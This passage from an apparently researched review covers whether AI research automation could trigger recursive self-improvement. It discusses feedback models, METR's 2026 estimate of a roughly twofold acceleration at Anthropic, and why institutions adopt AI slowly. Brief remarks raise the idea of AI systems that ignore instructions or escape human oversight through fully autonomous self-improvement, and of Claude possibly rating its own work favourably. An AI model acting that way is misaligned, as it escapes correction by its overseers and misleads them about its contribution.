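The 10% is only an illustration, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the real share. The share is probably rising fast, since OpenAI's use of research compute for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Companies may also have been slow to adjust their budgets to AI, in which case the share would understate what AI contributes. But even if running models took up half of the research budget, the product would be only about 0.5 to 1, so the spending method would still give sceptics some support. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

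In his follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions the value of λ, which measures how much extra researchers add to progress. The experiments he reviews suggest that running more agents in parallel helps them solve many problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones. The gains on hard problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Ho and Whitfill's λ of 1.40 comes from human researchers, who differ from one another far more than copies of one model do. If the λ for agents were 0.5 and β stayed at about 1, *r* would be about 0.5, and even full automation wouldn't lead to acceleration. Naam grants that there is less experimental evidence on this than he would like.

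### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Jones's equation has no term for the chips that companies use to run experiments. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether a company can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If it can, adding many AI researchers would speed up progress even on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, most of them would have nothing to do. Whitfill and Wu examined how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

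Much depends on how large an experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a full training run, and a company divides its chips equally between experiments and full runs. It can then do 100 experiments for every full run. Better algorithms make the experiments and the full run more efficient by the same factor, so the company can still do only 100 experiments per full run.

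It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small training runs, and AI researchers might find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be a cheap way to learn more. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of labour and compute would be more convincing but expensive.

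Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements had helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until the company had enough compute to benefit from it, and automated research would soon stall on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers working with fixed compute might instead develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

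### Growth spurts

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there, because each of the three numbers can fall as AI uses up the easiest improvements. If the product fell back below 1, the acceleration would be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

In the apple-picking model, this happens because agents find the easy improvements and then get stuck. METR looked for this pattern in attempts to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. Interviews with human contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research inside AI companies.

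If the pattern holds more widely, it also weakens a second loop in Cunningham and colleagues' analysis. AI can reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, which lets a company run more agents on the same chips. In principle, this could push the company over the threshold when better training alone would not, but it helps very little if the extra agents cannot make further improvements.

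A spurt can also end because AI improves only one of two algorithms that training depends on. If both use the same amount of compute at the start, making the improving one 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once it is ten times as efficient as the other, a further 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. A product that started at 1.5 would by then be below 0.3.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at temporary acceleration through a different argument. He adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the number of people each infected person infects. His version is *χa*/*σ*, where *a* is how much better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that potential gain that survives the company's development process, and *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one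 development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. When the best ideas within one approach to AI run out, *σ* rises and the ratio falls below 1 again, though a scientific breakthrough could raise it.

The threshold is close to Cunningham and colleagues', but the term *χ* shows explicitly how much depends on how a company works. If a company loses half of the potential gain because reviewers reject agents' work or experiments sit in a queue, its reproduction number is half what it could be. A company can raise *χ* by reorganising, without a better AI model or removing people from the process. In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on staff or chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a company has crossed the threshold, and a company that has crossed it may at first look the same as one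 that is merely speeding up.

Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none of them could alone. Two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1. Estimates for a single company, such as the 0.56 for Anthropic, could leave out these gains from other companies.

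### How long each round takes

The equations so far assume that every gain in efficiency immediately adds research labour. With an *r* of 1.4, the ninth doubling of efficiency would take about two weeks, yet some training runs at the leading companies take three months or more. Ord argues that the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, matters much more than these models allow for.

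It matters most for the claim that AI capabilities could become infinite in finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. Jones's equation gives this result whenever AI does all the research and *r* stays above 1. In the example with an *r* of 1.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He also shows that the infinity depends on treating the feedback as continuous.

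Real improvements come in rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capabilities are still finite on that date, however large the gains.

Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Infinitely many rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. In that case, even enormous gains in each round would not produce infinite growth in a finite time. If the rounds shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

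The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of the fast kind in 1985. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. But developing and manufacturing a new generation of chips takes time, and faster thinking can't shorten that indefinitely. Ord considers it highly unlikely that any of these loops could be made arbitrarily short.

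Ord's argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in the more common sense of years of progress in months. Growth can be faster than exponential even if every round takes the same time. If three successive three-month rounds multiplied efficiency by 2, then 4, then 16, efficiency would be 128 times its starting level after nine months. Ord thinks that self-improvement, if it kept accelerating, would by default produce this kind of growth, which is very fast but never infinite.

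In Burtsev's model, an extra gain in capability can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a company can do. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain can at most double every six months. To make it double sooner, the company would have to shorten the cycle, since more chips would not help.

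## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

Whether the feedback is close to sustaining itself depends on how much AI has already sped up research, and only the AI companies have the records needed to measure this. They mostly publish counts of code and tasks, which are easy to collect but are very indirect measures of the pace of AI progress. The closest measurement comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold and attributed most of it to AI, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence.

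### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after an investigation from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents over time, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and tokens to run them.

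The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as it had in the two years before October 2025.

The unreleased models matter a great deal to this result because they make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue this from the public models alone. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR could place such models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access.

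The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The result also depends on where the trend is split. When Anthropic fitted its own trend in April 2026, a split at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.86, while a split at the next model, Opus 4.6, gave 4.28. The later split left so few models after it that one strong model could determine the slope.

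METR therefore based its conclusion on all the evidence the team saw, not only the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some of the team disagreed.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the sceptics who attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on chips. Other causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

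METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. This is a subjective judgement with wide uncertainty, and METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so the AI progress multiplier would be about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, which is METR's low figure, the same 80% would give a multiplier of about 1.2. These rough calculations leave out any help that Anthropic was already getting from AI before October 2025.

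Most of the help came from people using AI as an assistant. Brinsa cites a researcher who said colleagues used to skip some experiments that needed a day or two of coding, but test many more ideas with AI. Staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

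METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, gives the full list of reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration. It could be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, because Anthropic is automating more of its research, or because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

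Readers cannot weigh these possibilities for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

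Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument, but the redactions leave outsiders with little to rely on besides METR's track record and independence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of its judgement.

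### Whether the report overturns Anthropic's earlier finding

In September 2026 Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Its published estimates rose over the following weeks. Most of them appeared in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it.

| Source | Estimated pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twofold |
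| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's report, November 2026 | About 1.9 times on the AECI |

Anthropic was less sure in private than the first row suggests. Brinsa reports that the unpublished version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the unpublished version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

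The difference matters because Anthropic has committed to thresholds for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, reads her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic has since crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

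The September finding is probably out of date, though METR has not shown that it was wrong when Anthropic made it. Adding newer unreleased models raised the figure from 1.7 to 1.9, as Infobae explains, so the increase reflects later progress. A true figure of 1.3 would still fit METR's stated uncertainty, so it makes little sense to treat 1.9 and 2.1 as different results.

Measurements made outside the companies are also inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trend lines by how well each predicted held-out data. By April 2026, three of four capability metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, the first of which came out in 2024, well before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20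 November 2026) reports that METR's tests of public models found rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research, but also that those skills were getting harder to measure.

### Research output

A company could be improving its models faster because it is producing more good research. Measuring research output would show more directly how much AI is helping, but nobody has a good measure. Anthropic comes closest with an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias Claude has about its own work could affect the result. The index also doesn't show how much Claude's work added to progress. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the research, Anthropic might progress almost as fast without Claude.

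Choosing what to try next is one of the hardest parts of research to automate. Anthropic tested Claude on moments when the human researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Claude proposed a better next step 64% of the time. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of decisions, including those people got right.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The term describes the system's abilities and doesn't indicate how much faster the company's research is going.

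Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more of a researcher's job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and let them work towards their own results. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the research in both cases. A further run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol instead, gave similar results.

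Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and authors may judge a machine's attempt at their own research question harshly. Still, the result is consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was mostly helping people do research. It also shows how a company could automate nearly all its engineering and still depend on people for research.

### Tasks completed

Companies can count tasks more easily than they can judge research, but a count depends on what qualifies as a success. OpenAI reported that people had to help with over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An agent that needs help may still save a lot of time, but a researcher has to stay available. If OpenAI counted only the tasks that agents finished alone, its success rate for tasks of this length would fall by more than half.

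Ramez Naam thinks data of this kind undermine the usual forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's time horizons with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

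Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work. A METR study from March 2026 supports him. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests of the well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Real-world success rates may understate progress because staff decide which tasks to give to agents. As models improve, staff may hand over harder and vaguer work, so the success rate could stay flat while the models get much better. Naam's data also don't directly contradict METR's November report. METR measured Anthropic's progress on benchmarks, whereas Naam uses almost no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic could be improving twice as fast on well-specified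 tasks while agents at every company still struggle with messy ones.

### Code written

The most widely quoted figures are about code, which is the least direct measure of AI progress. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, by the company's own count, and Alphabet has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google. These percentages show how much of the code AI wrote, but not how much more the company gets done. If Claude wrote exactly what engineers would have written, at the same speed, its share could reach 100% without any speed-up.

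Anthropic also reports that code output per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, Claude's code in late 2025 was somewhat worse than its engineers' code.

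Even if the eightfold increase in code is overstated, it could still mean a large gain. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions it implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A simple example, not Kwa's own, shows why this is plausible. Suppose 1% more code raises a researcher's output by a third of a per cent. Eight times as much code would then double output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

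Kwa also gives reasons why the true gain could be smaller. AI might use more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job. If only half of the increase is real, the gain in the example drops from 2 to about 1.6. Researchers may also be writing low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa suggests that AI might make people more than 20 times as fast at such code, but that the code might be worth only 5–20% as much. At 20 times the speed, an hour's work would then produce between one and four times as much value as it used to. Some researchers may also be writing more code because they enjoy it.

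Even if each researcher's output really doubled, the company's research would not, because it also needs compute. Kwa guesses that a company's overall R&D will go twice as fast when its researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. By that guess, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 would have been enough to double the speed of its R&D. Yet Anthropic's system card for Mythos put the overall gain "well short of" twofold. Either the staff overestimated their gain or scarce compute held the company back more than Kwa assumes.

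### Why self-reports mislead

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

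The measured slowdown is out of date because the developers were using early-2025 tools such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the gap between what they believed and what was measured is still relevant. They thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, while the measured ratio was 1.19, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR tried to update the trial, but better AI had made it harder to run. Developers tended to hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because random assignment might have forced them to do those tasks without it. METR (2026) therefore said in February that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. The heaviest AI users were probably missing from the trial too. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing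 to do slow work by hand.

With trials getting harder, most recent figures come from surveys.

| When | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers | 1.4- to 2-fold in the value of their work (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Fourfold in output with Mythos Preview (median) |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff in informal Slack polls | About 12-fold in their own work with the best internal model (average) |

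METR ran the first survey, and its *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt the size of the reported gain. METR asked people about the value of their work, which may partly explain why their answers were so much lower than Anthropic's. Finishing a report in a quarter of the time doesn't make it four times as valuable, and people might spend the time they save on things that matter less.

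Staff answered the October polls by clicking emoji, and METR treats the result as very weak evidence. The average was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. An error like the one in the 2025 trial would only reduce a 12-fold personal gain to 8-fold, so it can't explain the whole gap between that gain and a twofold rise in the pace of progress. Some of the gap could be real, because faster staff still have to wait for chips and many of their extra experiments will find nothing useful.

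Companies have also used such surveys to argue that the risks are low. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing, and overly coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to the more capable Mythos Preview.

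METR also objected more broadly in May that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this speed-up was already happening.

### The missing data

The quickest way to learn more would be for Anthropic to publish what it removed from METR's report, or to let several independent groups see it. The most useful records would show algorithmic efficiency over time alongside staff numbers, compute for experiments and spending on AI agents. Outsiders could then check whether AI explains the acceleration better than hiring does. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its thresholds.

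METR's figure covers only Anthropic, so other companies would have to provide the same data. Comparing METR's findings with Naam's would require Anthropic's success rates on real work and index scores for the unreleased models at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI could also publish what share of its research compute went to coding agents before the 100-fold rise, since a rise from 0.1% to 10% would mean something very different from a rise from 0.001% to 0.1%.

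METR's researchers have also tried alternatives to a trial. Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the staff's productivity gains. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that discovery had sped up. Both methods are cheap, but transcripts don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, and public records leave out whatever companies keep secret.

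An experiment inside a company would provide better evidence. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but a company could give randomly chosen teams its newest model a few weeks before the others. Each team would keep the same staff and chips. Senior researchers could then judge the results without knowing which model each team had used. This would measure how much more research a company produces with a better model, which economists most need to know to work out whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. If teams needed time to reorganise their work around the new model, the early teams would gain less than the whole company eventually would, so the company would have to repeat the comparison over several releases.

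## Can AI capabilities take off while other institutions change slowly?

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A hospital or a bank doesn't change twice as fast as a result, because its staff have to learn what the new models can do, and its managers have to decide which work to hand over and who answers for mistakes. Capabilities could therefore take off well before most organisations change much, as long as AI companies can keep improving their models without waiting for everyone else. They probably can for skills they can test on their own computers, such as programming, but this is much less certain for other skills.

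### The case for separating the two takeoffs

In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complains that people confuse how quickly models improve with how quickly the economy and society change as a result. He accepts that AI will shorten the time needed for each gain in capability. But before a better model changes how an insurer works, someone has to deal with legal compliance, connect the model to old computer systems and get people used to it. Court cases and political opposition can add delays.

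Krier considers whether AI could get around these obstacles. India's pharmaceutical industry similarly bypassed Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs. Even so, Indian firms needed years of trial and error and dealings with regulators before they reshaped the industry.

Krier also imagines an economy in which AI agents trade mostly with each other. For example, someone might ask an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system would pay a second agent for a data centre, which would pay a third for copper and steel, and so on. Such an economy could grow without waiting for human shoppers. But the agents would still have to deal with biology, property law, power grids and human judgements about acceptable risk, so he doubts that the wider economy will grow faster than exponentially this decade, even if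 models keep improving rapidly.

Much could also happen in this example before those limits matter. A boom in mines and data centres would be a huge economic change even if no patient had yet received the drug. Krier also assumes that AI systems will broadly follow instructions, and permits would not slow down a system that ignored them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal". They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them happen at different speeds.

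In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages, using software engineering as his example. First, models get better at code. Second, companies turn the models into products such as coding agents. Third, early adopters work out how to use these products well. Fourth, whole industries adapt by reorganising. For example, teams might have software made for their own needs instead of buying a product designed for millions of people. Narayanan thinks this adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

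The number of people who have access to an AI capability can be a misleading guide to how many use it. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI first offered one. They also cite a survey in which 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures are too old to describe current use.

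### What would happen under RSI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most important limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. The obstacle is coordination, and more capable software would not obviously help.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain about this than their main argument suggests. In a footnote, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI companies achieve RSI. In the July keynote, Narayanan defended the framework as valid "unless and until" something like RSI makes the future unlike the past, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a September 2026 post, he identified "full RSI", a closed loop without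 enough human oversight, as the point where people could lose control, and suggested regulating it.

These positions aren't fully consistent, because if the limits are entirely external, RSI shouldn't undermine the thesis. The concession makes more sense if RSI might produce AI that, unlike electricity, can reorganise work as well as do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the stronger claim that external bottlenecks limit the *building* of powerful AI as well as its use. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of their original essay, takes this to mean that each round of AI progress can't start until people have widely deployed the last one. If so, capabilities could never get far ahead of institutions, and there would be little point in distinguishing between the two takeoffs.

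That seems too strong for programming and AI research, because AI companies use new models in their own work almost immediately and can test the results by running them. It is more plausible for skills such as treating patients or managing a construction project, where an AI company learns what went wrong only after someone outside has tried the model. Krier takes the weaker view that deployment supplies useful data, reveals a model's weaknesses and helps pay for the next one.

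### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' economic model separates narrow AI capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Better algorithms can improve both, but only the narrow capabilities help to find further improvements. Progress in algorithms can therefore accelerate even if broad capabilities stall.

How fast broad capabilities grow depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much of each gain passes through to broad capabilities. This pass-through can change as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1% gain in efficiency a "superelasticity". If the superelasticity is negative enough, broad capabilities will not accelerate even while algorithmic progress does.

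Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 0.3% faster. After efficiency has doubled five times, the growth rates would compare with the initial rates as follows.

| Superelasticity | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times the initial rate | 2.8 times the initial rate |
| −0.15 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| −0.3 | 2.8 times | Same as at the start |
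| −0.5 | 2.8 times | Half the initial rate |

These inputs are invented, but the last row shows how extreme the split could become. An AI company would see its research advance rapidly while its customers saw progress slow.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why the pass-through might fall. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling alone might make AI superhuman at improving algorithms, while other practical skills may need data that nobody has collected. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to favour software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Computational chemists might find important new materials while progress stayed slow in messier fields.

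They also estimate that the superelasticity is close to zero, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark. It shows that general benchmark scores have kept responding to extra compute, but it is weak evidence about the skills that benchmarks leave out.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split is a simplification. An AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. *Lab vs. Life* mentions a similar suggestion, that a superhuman coder might have picked up planning skills useful in other kinds of work. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with a narrow acceleration,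 but it doesn't rule out a broad one.

The model's narrow acceleration describes what AI can do. Krier's obstacles, such as courts and old computer systems, would further limit what organisations do with it, so even AI with very broad capabilities could go mostly unused for years.

### Automatable and automated research

Like other organisations, AI companies can fail to use what their models can do. R&D that is automatable, in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, becomes automated only when a company hands the work over to its models. Managers may not trust the models yet, or regulators may require people to approve certain steps.

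Slow organisational change matters for dating a takeoff. If AI became able to automate research in January but a company took until the following January to reorganise, the effect on the pace of progress would come up to a year after the capability. A forecaster who defined the milestone by what AI could do would be right about the date but might be surprised by how little had changed.

Narayanan argues that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people to do the work between tasks that is hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to notice problems.

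A company might also choose not to automate research. Narayanan quotes an OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely.

Still, AI companies have fewer reasons to adapt slowly than almost any other organisation. Their staff understand the technology and don't need a customer's permission to change how they work. Anthropic's engineers took about three years to go from writing their own code to supervising agents, and other organisations should, if anything, take longer.

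### Why organisations have lagged before

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. By about 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

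A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The machines had to stand near the shafts, often on several floors. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the rest, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one place no longer stopped the whole factory.

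Owners had little reason to scrap a steam plant that still worked, so the new layout spread slowly. When it became common in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew much faster. David found that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration. In his keynote, Narayanan concludes that electricity failed as a "drop-in replacement" for steam, and that factories took 40 years to learn to use it. He adds that the change also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

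Forty years is a poor forecast for AI, however, because a firm can get a better model on the day of its release and doesn't need a new building to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But firms still have to redesign the work, as they did in the past. Nobody knows how much of those 40 years went on redesign and how much on waiting for old buildings and engines to wear out.

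Redesign can also make a useful technology look useless for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes 10 of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes around AI. Its measured output falls by about 10%, because official statistics mostly don't count better processes as output. Later, the new processes raise output, and productivity appears to jump because the statistics never recorded the investment.

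When the three economists corrected American statistics for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. Weak productivity figures could therefore mean either that firms are getting little from AI or that they are still reorganising.

### Adoption and results so far

By May 2026, the wider economy showed little sign of transformation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the writer Derek Thompson accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly. Thompson pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

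Cunningham and colleagues summarise a survey of over 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

An expected gain of 1.4% over three years is tiny beside any forecast of an AI takeoff. But this is an average, and it would be the same if one firm in ten expected a 14% gain and the rest expected none. Executives were also looking back over years when AI agents were much weaker, so their past experience may be a bad guide to what they do next.

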